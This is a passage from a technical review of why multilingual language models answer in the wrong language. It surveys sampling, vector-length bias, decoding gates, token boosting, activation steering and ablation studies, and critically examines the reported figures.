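Nucleus sampling throws out unlikely tokens, so a wrong-language token can come up only where it is fairly likely. Marchisio and colleagues measured how uncertain a model's predictions were at such places. They had Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts at a temperature of 0.7, with $p$ at 0.75 and 100 tokens per answer. Five answers contained English, with nine confusion points between them. At each of the 1,500 positions, the researchers counted the tokens left in the nucleus and calculated the Shannon entropy,

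$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Entropy averaged 1.23 at the confusion points and 0.36 everywhere else. The number of candidate tokens averaged 3.56 at the confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere. In one answer, the English word "called" was only the third most likely token, but it had a 22.1% chance of being sampled and was chosen. The model was no more uncertain overall in answers that contained English than in clean ones, so the extra uncertainty was local to the switch.

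Nine points from one model in one language are a very small sample. The result is also partly guaranteed, because sampling can pick a token other than the most likely one only where there are at least two candidates. Uncertainty alone doesn't produce a switch, since a position with four Chinese candidates is as uncertain as one with three Chinese candidates and an English one, but only the second can produce an English word. The measurements show where English words appear, but they don't explain why an English word was among the few best candidates in a Chinese sentence.

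### Taking the randomness away

If random sampling causes the errors, greedy decoding should remove them. Marchisio and colleagues ran Command R at five temperatures and got these pass rates, in percent. The word-level rates cover the six languages with non-Latin scripts.

| Temperature | Monolingual, words | Monolingual, lines | Cross-lingual, words | Cross-lingual, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
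| 0 (greedy) | 97.2 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 68.1 |
| 0.3 | 96.3 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 68.1 |
| 0.5 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| 0.7 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| 1 | 86.5 | 96.8 | 80.1 | 64.0 |

Temperature strongly affects how often stray English words appear. At a temperature of 1, 13.5% of the monolingual answers that passed the line check contained an English word, compared with 2.8% under greedy decoding, so random sampling accounts for roughly four fifths of those errors. The paper's table gives the pass rate at this temperature as 86.5%, but its running text gives 83.5%. Japanese and Chinese had the lowest pass rates, both below 75%. At the benchmark's own setting of 0.3, the failure rate was 3.7%, and greedy decoding removed only about a quarter of those failures.

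Sampling does not explain most of the whole-line switches, however. Nearly a third of the cross-lingual answers failed the line check with no randomness in decoding, and raising the temperature to 1 increased the failure rate by only four points.

Beam search gives further evidence against chance. It extends several partial answers side by side and returns the most probable complete one that it finds. If wrong-language answers were accidents, a wider search for the most probable answer should turn up fewer of them. With ten partial answers instead of one, Command R's monolingual word-level rate did rise, from 97.8 to 99.0, but its cross-lingual line-level rate fell from 74.1 to 68.4. In languages outside the Indo-European family it fell from 73.9 to 65.6. Apparently the model often gives the wrong-language answer the higher probability as a whole. (A beam of one is the same thing as greedy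 decoding, yet the pass rate is 74.1 here and 68.1 in the temperature experiment, so only the trends within each experiment are safe to compare.)

### When the wrong word is the most likely one

Zhang and colleagues also found that greedy decoding removed few of the stray words in Qwen3-8B. They tested translations whose references contain no Latin letters, mostly into languages such as Hebrew and Thai. Greedy decoding reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. They report that this is because the wrong-language token was already the most likely one at 56.74% of confusion points.

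That percentage is somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' summary for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference repeats it in the text, but the table gives 43.26% for Qwen3-8B and 56.74% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have confused a share with its complement, or one model with the other. Either way, the wrong token ranked first at roughly half of the points, where greedy decoding can't help.

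At 99.3% of the points, a token in the right language was among the top three. This suggests that the model almost always has a way to continue in the right language. It is weaker evidence that the model could have produced the right word, because any Hebrew token counts, even a single letter that begins hundreds of words.

Zhang and colleagues explain why the wrong token might rank first by pointing to the output vocabulary layer, where a long token vector can make up for a poor match in direction.

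A poster by Zhang and colleagues reports a case in which Qwen3-8B inserted a Chinese word while translating an English sentence into Hebrew. The word, 更加 ("more"), matches the meaning of a word in the English sentence. The Chinese token had a probability of 26.17% and a vector of length 1.64, compared with 20.41% and 1.07 for the best Hebrew candidate, a two-letter fragment.

The poster gives no scores, but a score of about 15.5 for the Hebrew fragment fits its percentages. The Chinese word must then have scored 15.75, since a lead of 0.25 makes a token $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28, times as likely. Dividing each score by the length of its vector leaves only the match in direction:

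$$\frac{15.5}{1.07} = 14.5 \quad \text{(Hebrew)}, \qquad \frac{15.75}{1.64} = 9.6 \quad \text{(Chinese)}.$$

After this adjustment, the Hebrew fragment is more than a hundred times as likely as the Chinese word. On the poster, both Chinese words in the original top ten drop out, and all ten new top candidates are Hebrew.

To see how general the imbalance is, the researchers calculated what share of each script's tokens had vectors among the longest 5% in each model. With no imbalance, every share would be 5%. The table lists these shares beside the percentage of translations with stray characters.

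| Model | Chinese/Japanese tokens with long vectors | Translations with stray Chinese/Japanese | Latin tokens with long vectors | Translations with stray Latin | Other scripts' tokens with long vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.74 | 4.5 | 4.61 | 12.1 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.52 | 1.0 | 5.50 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.38 | 3.0 | 5.95 | 8.4 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 0.2 | 5.04 | 1.0 | 2.40 |

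Long vectors are rare in the scripts that these models were translating into, but the number of long vectors predicts confusion only loosely across models. Chinese and Japanese intrusions are most common in the model with the most long Chinese and Japanese vectors and least common in the one with the fewest, but Llama 3.1 8B has three times as many intrusions as Qwen3-30B despite having fewer long vectors. There is hardly any pattern for Latin letters. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS has no Chinese or Japanese tokens in its long-vector group, yet 0.38% of its answers to coding problems contained Chinese or Japanese characters.

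The conference summary allows a rough estimate of how much vector length explains. If its columns show how often a wrong-language token came first, dividing by length cut that share from 43.26% to 14.18% in Qwen3-8B, from 35.46% to 19.86% in Qwen3-30B and from 56.74% to 26.24% in Llama 3.1 8B, a reduction of 44% to 67%. Zhang and colleagues say that length explains only some of the errors. It can't explain English words in Chinese text, because both languages have long vectors, or confusion between two languages with short vectors.

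Calling length a bias is also a little misleading, because training adjusts the vectors and the states together, and a long vector may just be how a model makes common words likely. Dividing out the length gives a useful second ranking, but not necessarily a truer picture of what the model predicts.

### Shortening the Chinese vectors

If long vectors are the problem, one could simply shorten them. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothie-Qwen*, did this to a Qwen coding model with 14 billion parameters. They multiplied the vector of each token by a factor

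$$S = 1 - (1 - m)\,\frac{\log\big(1 + (s-1)\,r\big)}{\log s},$$

where $r$ is the token's risk of producing Chinese, $m$ is the smallest factor allowed and $s$ controls how steeply the factor falls. A Chinese character has a risk of 1, so its factor is $m$. Some tokens hold only part of a character. For these, the researchers attach random other tokens and count how often a Chinese character results. If that happens in 12 of 100 trials, the risk is 0.12, and with $m = 0.5$ and $s = 10$ the token keeps 84% of its length. Shortening has an odd side effect on tokens with negative scores, because halving −10 gives −5, which makes the token more likely. The researchers found that Chinese tokens nearly always score above zero.

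*Smoothie-Qwen* claims in its abstract to cut "unintended Chinese output" by over 95%, but the figure comes from a test on 1,000 Korean prompts that explicitly asked for a Chinese translation, such as the Chinese for "refrigerator". The suppression score on those prompts rose from 0.19 to 0.95, so the edited model mostly failed to do what the user had asked. On ordinary Korean exam questions, the unedited model already scored 0.995 and 0.990, which left almost nothing to repair, and accuracy barely changed after the edit. dnotitia's *Smoothie Qwen*, the download page for a version of Qwen3-8B with the same change, gives no measurements. They would have been useful because Zhang and colleagues found many long Chinese vectors in that model.

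When a user asked for the numbers one to three in Chinese, the edited model gave their pronunciation in Latin letters and left out the characters. Asked for Python code with Chinese comments, it wrote correct code with mostly English comments. Suppressing a script at the last step left much of the content in place, at least in these few cases. But a fixed edit can't distinguish a Chinese word the user wants from one that is a mistake, so it can only reduce unwanted Chinese by also suppressing Chinese the user wants.

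### A gate that reads the final state

Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer network with fewer than a million parameters, the Language Confusion Gate, to block only the mistakes. At each position, it uses the model's final state to predict which of four families of tokens may come next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and all other scripts.

No human labelled the training data. The researchers froze the language model, ran it on about 78,000 texts in more than 200 languages, and divided every score by the length of its vector. For each position they kept the set $C$ of top candidates after this adjustment and gave each family $F_i$ the label

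$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C \cap F_i \neq \emptyset, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the adjusted candidates for a Hebrew sentence are all Hebrew, the gate learns to allow only the "other scripts" group, which includes Hebrew. If the sentence is about to mention Python, some Latin tokens should appear among the candidates, and the gate learns to allow both groups.

During generation, the gate removes tokens from families it has not allowed, but never symbols or other scripts. It always allows the script of the previous word, and it removes nothing when none of the model's top candidates belongs to an allowed family. It changes the candidates for only 0.33% to 0.38% of tokens and adds about 0.4% to the computation. According to the poster, Alibaba uses it in its production system for Qwen.

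Stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell to 0.4% of translations or less in all four models in the table above, and stray Latin letters fell to between 0.4% and 2.9%. Translation quality stayed the same or rose slightly. To see what the adjustment for length contributed, the researchers also trained a gate on the unadjusted scores. In Qwen3-8B, that gate cut Chinese and Japanese intrusions from 4.5% to 0.5%, and the adjusted gate cut them to 0.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unadjusted gate cut them only from 3.0% to 2.0%, while the adjusted gate cut them to 0.4%. The adjustment helped in both models, though much of the gain in Qwen3-8B did not depend on it.

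The gate had some drawbacks. It allowed the English word in only 86.7% of the cases where human judges had found the English natural. When the reference translations did contain Latin letters, Qwen3-8B's use of them fell from 46.34% of translations to 25.90%, below the 38.36% in the references. The share of coding problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 86.67% to 84.36%.

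### Two readings of the gate

The labels come from the model's own predictions, so the gate gets almost no outside information about the right language. The final state must already have contained enough information to choose it, and the last step used that information poorly. Sampling and vector length therefore seem sufficient to cause many stray words, without a fault earlier in the network.

The same fact also fits the separate-control account. If the final state specifies the language, but that information has too little influence on the next word, then the model in effect has a weak control over output language. The late neurons that push Llama 3 8B towards English could weaken that influence, as long vectors do.

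The gate can't show which description is better, because it reads the same state as the output vocabulary layer, and a fixed formula determines its labels from that state. A small network can learn to approximate such a formula even if the model has no distinct signal for language. The gate would classify a state as Hebrew simply because it lies close to many Hebrew word vectors.

The gate also doesn't prevent whole-response confusion. All the translation prompts named the target language, and the gate always allows the script of the previous word, so an answer that began in English could continue in English. Because the gate works on scripts rather than languages, it also can't stop an English word from appearing in a Spanish sentence.

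### Pushing whole answers into the right language

*Language-Aware Token Boosting* deals with the whole-response case. The researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct summarise news articles in eight languages and added a constant $\alpha$ to the score of every token in the target language's script. For two such tokens $m$ and $n$, with scores $v_m$ and $v_n$, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{y'_m}{y'_n} = \frac{e^{v_m + \alpha}}{e^{v_n + \alpha}} = \frac{e^{v_m}}{e^{v_n}} = \frac{y_m}{y_n}.$$

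Here $y$ is a token's probability before the change and $y'$ its probability after it. The change affects only the balance between the target script and everything else, so a Thai token that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. If Thai tokens have a combined probability of 20%, their odds are 1 to 4. An $\alpha$ of 3 multiplies those odds by $e^3$, about 20, which raises the combined probability to 83%.

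The researchers also tried a prompt that stated the output language explicitly. The table gives the percentage of summaries in the wrong language for five of the eight.

| Language | Plain prompt | Prompt names the language | With boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 92.5 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Chinese | 98.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| Korean | 99.6 | 27.3 | 10.4 |
| Arabic | 98.3 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| French | 40.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

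English and French words use the same letters, so the boost raises both and can't favour French. The drop in French from 40.6% to 0.2% must have another cause, most likely that the boosted runs also named the language in the prompt. The fair measure of boosting is therefore the change from the second column to the third, which is still large in Korean and Chinese.

Boosting did not hurt the summaries. ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, rose from 20.4 with the explicit prompt to 20.8 with boosting in Russian, and from 14.7 to 16.4 in Korean. Once something outside the model fixed the language, the model's own ranking of words within that language was good enough. This is consistent with the content being sound and only the choice of language having failed. The scores don't show where in the model the failure arose, because a strong enough push at the output can overrule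 a wrong choice made in any earlier layer.

The effect of the explicit prompt is harder to explain by sampling or vector length. Adding the instruction cut the share of wrong-language Arabic summaries from 98.3% to 5.6%, although it did not change the output vocabulary or, presumably, the sampling settings. The instruction must have changed the state that reaches the last step, so for most of these summaries the model had gone wrong before it scored or drew any token.

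## Can the output language be changed without changing the content?

Naming the output language in a prompt changes both the prompt's text and the model's internal state, while steering changes only the internal state. If the separate-control account is right, steering should produce the same answer in another language. Several groups have tried this since 2025, mostly to reduce language confusion.

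### The idea in two numbers

Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, one for the concept and one for the language. The concept is 3 for "boat" and 4 for "ship", and the language is +1 for English and −1 for Korean. A model about to write "boat" in English is at (3, 1). Adding (0, −2) moves it to (3, −1), which is the same concept in Korean. Adding (0.5, −2) instead moves it to (3.5, −1), which is also Korean but halfway between "boat" and "ship". If concept and language are entangled, every addition that changes the language will also shift the concept.

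A careless measurement can produce the same side effect even in a model that represents language and content separately. Suppose researchers average three English sentences with concepts 1, 3 and 5, and three unrelated Korean sentences with concepts 2, 3.5 and 5. The averages, written as (concept, language), are (3, 1) and (3.5, −1), and their difference is (0.5, −2). If the Korean sentences were translations of the English ones, both concept averages would be 3 and the difference would be (0, −2). Most of the studies therefore use parallel text, in which the same sentences appear in every language.

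The strength of the push matters too. Adding (0, −4) moves the state to (3, −3), three times as far from the midpoint as ordinary Korean is. The later layers have never processed such a state and may handle it badly.

### Building a vector from text

The simplest vector is a difference of means. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, ran FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with translations into 200 languages, through a model. At each layer they averaged the states of all tokens in language $l$ to get $v_l$. They averaged those vectors over all languages to get $c$, which should hold only the shared content, and subtracted it:

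$$r_l = v_l - c, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{r_t - r_s}{\lVert r_t - r_s \rVert}.$$

Here $s$ is the language of the prompt, $t$ is the language the user wants, and $\alpha$ is the length of the push. Since $c$ cancels in the subtraction, the push is the difference between the two languages' average states. When the user wants an answer in the language of the prompt, there is no other language to move away from, so the researchers add only $r_t$. They do this at every layer.

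Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, instead pooled the states from parallel sentences and took the first principal component $v$, the direction in which the states vary most. Because the sentences mean the same in each language, the largest difference should be the language itself. With $\bar h$ as the average state, they compute

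$$h' = h + s\,\big((h - \bar h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

This multiplies the state's distance from the average along $v$ by $1 + s$. With $s = -1$ the language coordinate becomes zero, and with $s = -3$ a state at −1 on the Korean side moves to +2 on the English side. The formula has no target language, so it would also move an English state to the Korean side.

In seven of the eight combinations of model and language pair, the best $s$ for matching English predictions was between −2.2 and −5. The exception was English and Hindi in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where it was +5, which pushes the state further in the direction it already leaned. The researchers conclude that the direction of greatest variation in that case reflected something other than language. Srivastav guards against this by keeping 150 principal components and choosing the one that best separates the two languages relative to their spread.

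Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, build vectors from sparse-autoencoder features and need text in only one language. They passed 100 sentences through a model and an autoencoder and kept the features that were active in every sentence. Most of these responded to things like punctuation and spacing. To filter them out, the researchers also ran 100 sequences of random tokens and discarded every feature that was active in all of those. Fewer than five features per language usually remained. The steering vector is

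$$v = \sum_{j \in S} \bar f_j\, d_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of features they use, $\bar f_j$ is the average activity of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. Without the random-token filter, the share of outputs in the right language fell about eighteenfold.

### How far steering moves the language

Sterz and colleagues tested their method, ReCoVeR, on three instruction-tuned models. On the benchmark's cross-lingual prompts, which are all in English, it raised the line-level score from 91.0 to 97.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 92.3 to 95.2 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 81.8 to 94.5 for Gemma 2 2B. (They describe this score as a percentage of lines, not of responses, so the values may not be comparable with earlier ones.)

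The models did far worse on MultiQ, a set of factual questions, when the question was in one non-English language and asked for an answer in another. Llama often answered in the language of the question. The table gives the percentage of lines in the requested language, then the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Trained" means ReCoVeR with a small additional correction trained on 4,400 example prompts and responses.

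| Model | Unsteered | LSI | ReCoVeR | ReCoVeR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1, 16.6 | 33.4, 13.8 | 93.7, 25.4 | 91.4, 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.0, 27.8 | 53.4, 23.8 | 88.1, 32.1 | 90.9, 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7, 17.9 | 41.0, 14.3 | 76.1, 27.4 | 83.0, 29.4 |

LSI, short for language-sensitive intervention, is an earlier method by Yunfan, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-time Intervention*. They trace confusion to the uneven mix of languages in the training text, which puts languages with little text at a disadvantage. A classifier first finds the dimensions of the state that best reveal the language. With $V_k$ for those dimensions when prompt $k$ includes a worked example, and $V_k^*$ for the same dimensions when it has only an instruction, the vector is

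$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_k - V_k^*\big).$$

Sterz and colleagues say LSI failed on MultiQ because its vector counters a bias towards English, whereas these models were mostly biased towards the language of the question. Wrong-language answers can therefore come from at least two different biases, and a vector that corrects one may not help with the other.

Steering changes the output language because of the vector's direction, not merely because it disturbs the model. Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5 2B along its Chinese direction at layer 18 on English prompts, and 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese. With a random vector of the same length, 2.7% were.

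Goncharov and colleagues gave models sentences that began in English and switched halfway to another language, then steered the models towards English. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering lowered an index of language mixing in the continuation from 0.64 to 0.03 for English and Chinese, compared with 0.02 for ordinary English input. For English and Russian, the strongest setting lowered the index to 0.01, but the researchers warn that such settings can produce repetitive or broken text. They also had to create the switches by machine-translating the second half of each sentence, and continuing such a text in Chinese isn't clearly an error.

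### What happens to the content

Steering raises accuracy in all three models in the MultiQ table, but part of the gain is automatic because Sterz and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is in the requested language. Dividing accuracy by the share of text in the right language gives a rough estimate of how often the right-language answers were correct. With steering, this estimate falls from about 50% to 27% for Llama, from 48% to 36% for Qwen, and from 50% to 36% for Gemma. The unsteered models may have followed the language request mainly on easier questions, which would explain some of the drop. Even so, the additional answers that steering moved into the right language seem to have been correct less often than those already in it.

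Training the correction brought Llama back to 44%, so the plain vector evidently left out something useful. In Gemma, the correction did less well on languages outside its training data. When the answer had to be in Turkish, the share of lines in Turkish was nearly the same with the plain vector (94.3%) and the trained one (93.8%), but accuracy fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. The language and quality of an answer can evidently change independently.

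Steering changed Llama's accuracy on translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by no more than 0.4 points in any of the five languages tested. But the model only had to print the right option, so the test can't show whether steering would preserve the facts in a written answer.

In an example from Sterz and colleagues, steering the output language also changed the content of the answer. A user asked Llama in German which star is closest to Earth and wanted the answer in French. Without steering, Llama replied in German that it was Proxima Centauri. With steering, it replied in clumsy French that it was the Sun, which is correct.

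Srivastav gives an example in which steering introduces a factual error. The prompt was a Chinese news sentence saying that the Nobel literature committee had given up trying to reach Bob Dylan. Without steering, Qwen replied in Chinese that the report was false but that Dylan had won the 2016 prize. When steered towards English at layer 18, it replied that he had never won it. Both replies dispute the report, so some of the content carried over. Srivastav calls such outputs semantically preserved, which seems too generous here, although the paper does not show how the model responds to an English prompt without steering.

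Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, had native speakers judge the content of answers from the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5 Instruct, rating 30 answers in each setting from 1 to 5. Their method, ITLC (inference-time language control), compresses the model's states in a way that best separates the languages, averages each language's compressed states, and converts the averages back into ordinary vectors. It then adds the difference between two languages' vectors at a middle layer.

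| Question and answer languages | Steered | Naturalness | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to English | no | 3.93 | 3.47 | 2.07 |
| English to Indonesian | yes | 2.77 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Indonesian to Indonesian | no | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Indonesian to English | yes | 3.40 | 2.33 | 2.03 |
| Thai to Thai | no | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| English to Thai | yes | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
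| Thai to English | yes | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

This is close to the comparison needed to test the separate-control account, because the model answered the English questions in English and, after steering, in Indonesian. Correctness hardly changed (2.07 and 2.00), but relevance fell by about a point. The steered Indonesian answers were also better than the model's unsteered answers to Indonesian questions, as one would expect if it understood the English questions better and could use that understanding when answering in Indonesian.

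The ratings are too low to show much more than this. Correctness was already near 2 in English, and the Thai answers were close to the bottom of the scale with or without steering. One Indonesian user wanted an email asking a lawyer to contest a red-light ticket. The steered English answer kept some of the request's words but rambled about a speech, two candidates and a lighted street instead.

The loss is clearest in translation. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B translate English sentences, either by naming the target language in the prompt or by omitting it and adding one sparse-autoencoder feature for that language (steering). Prompting for German produced German in 100% of outputs and steering did so in 97%, but BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 37.60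 with prompting to 18.31 with steering. BLEU also fell by roughly half in Spanish, French and Chinese, and by two thirds in Japanese.

### Prompting, steering, or both

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares steering methods on 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages. The model must answer each question in each target language. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is, as rated by another language model. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the difference of means scored 84.5 on average, compared with 67.7 for an instruction in English to use the target language. The other methods ranged from 80.1 for activating one language's neurons and silencing another's to 15.1 for principal components.

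*CLaS-Bench* computes its principal components from one language at a time, so they probably capture how Korean sentences differ from each other more than how Korean differs from English. This probably explains why that last result seems to contradict Goncharov and colleagues, who also used a principal component.

| Target language | Instruction in English | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.1 | 95.9 |
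| Chinese | 60.4 | 97.6 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 |
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 8.5 |

Steering did badly in several languages with little training text. Llama wrote acceptable Georgian and Maltese when asked to, so the problem must have been the vector rather than the model's knowledge of the language. More surprisingly, the instruction was what failed for English. Llama usually didn't follow an instruction to respond in English at the end of a question in another language. In the MultiQ tests, too, only 11.9% of Llama's lines were in English when the user asked for English, so this model's errors can't all come from a default to English.

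The comparison probably makes steering look better than it is. *CLaS-Bench* reports each steering method at its best layer and strength, apparently chosen using the same questions it was tested on, while the prompts had no such settings to tune. The relevance score also measures only whether an answer fits the question, not whether it is true.

On other tasks, whether prompting or steering works better depends on the length of the English text. Wong and colleagues had three models translate sentences, and multiplied the share of outputs in the right language by the BLEU score of those outputs. When the prompt didn't name the target language, their steering method averaged 21.8 and the difference of means 20.5, while a prompt that named it reached 30.8. Steering did better when the model had to read a passage in English and answer a question in another language, scoring 19.4 on F1, a measure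 of overlap with the correct answer, against 10.8 for the prompt. The prompted models nearly always answered in English, and the researchers suggest that the long English passage was hard for a single instruction to outweigh.

The unsteered models scored 13.2 on that task even without instructions about language. Names and numbers that are the same in both languages probably explain part of that score, and they make the steered score less impressive than it looks.

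Zwirner and colleagues tried prompting and steering together on a similar task, with 100 questions per target language. A judge model marked the answers. The last column is an estimate of how often the combination would reach the target language if prompting and steering succeeded independently of each other.

| Target language | Prompt only | Steering only | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
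| German | 36% | 38% | 84% | 60% |
| Spanish | 29% | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| Chinese | 20% | 82% | 96% | 86% |

The instruction and the steering vector together worked more often than they would if their successes were independent, which suggests that they act on the same quantity. An instruction too weak to change the language may still bring the model close enough to switching that a moderate push from the vector completes the change. This fits a weak signal for the output language, though the researchers chose the best of three features for each language, which somewhat inflates the steering results.

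Among answers in the right language, accuracy with both methods was 71% in German, 67% in Spanish and 57% in Chinese, compared with 75%, 62% and 65% for prompting alone. The prompting-alone figures come from only 20 to 36 answers per language, so the differences could easily be chance. The study has not been peer reviewed.

### Early layers matter too

Steering does not clearly work best near the end of the network, as it should if one mechanism there chose the output language. Nie and colleagues traced wrong-language answers to the last few layers, and *CLaS-Bench* also finds that language information becomes most distinct in the second half of Llama. But in the same benchmark, weak steering in the early layers was enough for a score above 80, while the later layers needed steering up to five times as strong. Strong steering ruined the text when applied in early layers but did little harm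 in late ones.

Sterz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on long prompts, leaving out the steering at one layer at a time. With steering at every layer, the model scored 90.5. The score fell most without steering at layer 1 or layer 2, and noticeably without it at layers 22 to 27. Leaving it out at the middle layers had less effect. The researchers suggest that reasoning in those layers happens in English-like states, where steering the language has little effect.

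Steering in the first layers may also work by changing how the model reads the prompt. ReCoVeR steers the states of the prompt as well as those of the generated text, so when a French question is steered towards German, the later layers receive states more like those of a German question. The model could then answer in German because it usually answers in the language of the question. Lopo and colleagues provide some evidence for this, though they steered at a middle layer. On the cross-lingual benchmark prompts, the base version of Qwen2.5 0.5B had an LPR of 19.8 without steering, 66.4 when they steered only the prompt, 80.5 when they steered only the generated text and 85.1 when they steered both.

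Srivastav steered two small models at one layer at a time and found that the best layer to steer depends on the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch.

| Model | Direction | Layers where steering worked well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, 24 layers | English to Chinese | 17 to 23 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | English to Spanish | 5 to 7 and 17 to 21 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Spanish to English | 12 to 17 |
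| Llama 3.2 1B, 16 layers | English to Chinese | 4 to 6 and 11 to 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English to Spanish | 4 to 10 and 14 to 16 |

Qwen strongly resisted steering into Chinese around layer 12, but not steering from Chinese into English. Steering at the last layer changed the output language easily, but the output tended to collapse into repetition. Srivastav suggests that the model defaults to English unless something keeps it in another language, so steering towards English needs less precision. If so, the control is asymmetrical, because the model has to do something active to write Chinese and much less to write English.

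### From a successful push to a mechanism

If adding a vector changes the output language, the later layers respond to that vector, but the model doesn't necessarily use that direction to choose a language. A developer can also make a model answer in Thai by adding a constant to the scores of all Thai tokens after the last layer, but this isn't evidence that the model normally computes that constant.

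A steering vector could act in much the same way. The difference between average English and Spanish states includes whatever makes English tokens more likely than Spanish ones. When Goncharov and colleagues add their correction in the last two layers, the model's predictions shift from Spanish words such as "muy" to English equivalents such as "very". The correction might change the model's own choice of language, or it might boost English tokens generally and leave the meaning in place.

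In Srivastav's formula, a strength of 1 moves the average English state to the average Chinese state's position along the chosen direction. The best settings in Qwen's middle and late layers were mostly 2 or 3. In the two-number example, a strength of 3 takes the state from +1 to −5, far beyond anything the model produces when it writes Korean. If this direction alone determined the output language, a strength of 1 should have been enough. Part of the signal probably lies in other directions, or later layers undo part of the shift.

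Lopo and colleagues, who work with up to 100 dimensions instead of one, got their best results at about half the average distance between two languages. But their prompts also named the language, so part of the effect came from the instruction.

Removing a direction comes closer to showing that the model uses it, because it takes away something the model itself put there. When Srivastav removed the language direction at Qwen's last layer, the share of Chinese characters in answers to Chinese prompts fell from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the output shifted towards English. In Llama 3.2 1B it fell from 93.4% to 26%. The last layer is a weak place for this test, though, because the output vocabulary layer takes that layer's state as its direct input. Removing what separates Chinese from English there will almost certainly affect which tokens are chosen, wherever in the network the output language was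 determined. Removing the direction in Qwen's early and middle layers left the output in Chinese. Srivastav concludes that the language signal is partly redundant. In the English and Spanish tests, the removal was even less complete.

Wong and colleagues removed two features per layer from Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well it predicted the next token of existing text. Removing the Portuguese features made its predictions clearly worse on Portuguese text and hardly changed them in other languages, so the model relies on these features when it processes Portuguese. The model may have become less likely to continue in Portuguese, or it may have lost some of its knowledge of Portuguese words and grammar, and the measurement doesn't distinguish between the two. Removing the English features had almost no effect. This could be because English needs no signal of its own, but the researchers offer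 another explanation, that English is so mixed with general concepts that the autoencoder can't isolate it.

Dumas and colleagues got the model to write "limone" by copying a natural state from one prompt into another. This is stronger evidence than a constructed vector, since the model computed that state itself. But these studies report no test that links such states to ordinary mistakes. Researchers could use Srivastav's method, which measures how English or how Chinese a state is at any layer, while a model answers Arabic prompts, some in Arabic and some mistakenly in English. If the measurement at some early layer predicted which answers would be in English, and if correcting it by its natural amount fixed those answers, the direction would very likely be part of how the model chooses its output language.

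### Steering models that tuning had confused

Most of these experiments don't test a model that answers in the wrong language because of adaptation. On the monolingual prompts, where English-only tuning causes this problem, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B already scored above 98 before steering, which left almost no room for improvement.

Gemma 2 2B is the nearest case. It often answered in English whatever the language of the prompt, and it scored 88.4 on the monolingual prompts. With plain steering it scored 87.8. Strengthening the signal for the user's language should have helped if a weak signal were the only problem, unless the vector or its strength was wrong for this setting. LSI raised the score to 90.2, and the version of ReCoVeR with the trained correction raised it to 98.1. Sterz and colleagues did not test Gemma's base model, so it isn't clear that instruction tuning caused the tendency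 to answer in English.

Lopo and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 0.5B before and after tuning and found that tuning reduced confusion, raising the LPR on cross-lingual prompts from 19.8 to 57.7. Steering raised the tuned model's LPR further, to 86.8 with vectors from the tuned model and 85.3 with vectors from the base model. The directions that separate languages therefore survived tuning nearly unchanged. This is evidence against Li and Murray's explanation that fine-tuning makes a model's states for different languages more alike, at least for this model and for tuning that did not cause confusion.

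The same comparison would be much more informative on a model that tuning had harmed. Command R Base and its English-only version would be good candidates because that tuning did so much damage in Arabic. Researchers could add the base model's Arabic vector to the tuned model at its natural strength. If the answers returned to Arabic with the same facts as the English ones, the tuning had probably only weakened or outweighed the signal for Arabic. If they returned to Arabic without those facts, a fault in choosing the language could explain only part of the damage.

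## What happens when the components that carry language are removed?

Steering shows that a model responds to outside intervention. Researchers can ablate components to find out what the model depends on without that intervention. The separate-control account predicts that removing the output-language control leaves the facts intact, and that removing the components that carry the content leaves the language intact. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation and look for it in people with brain injuries, for example when one patient can speak but not understand and another can understand but not speak.

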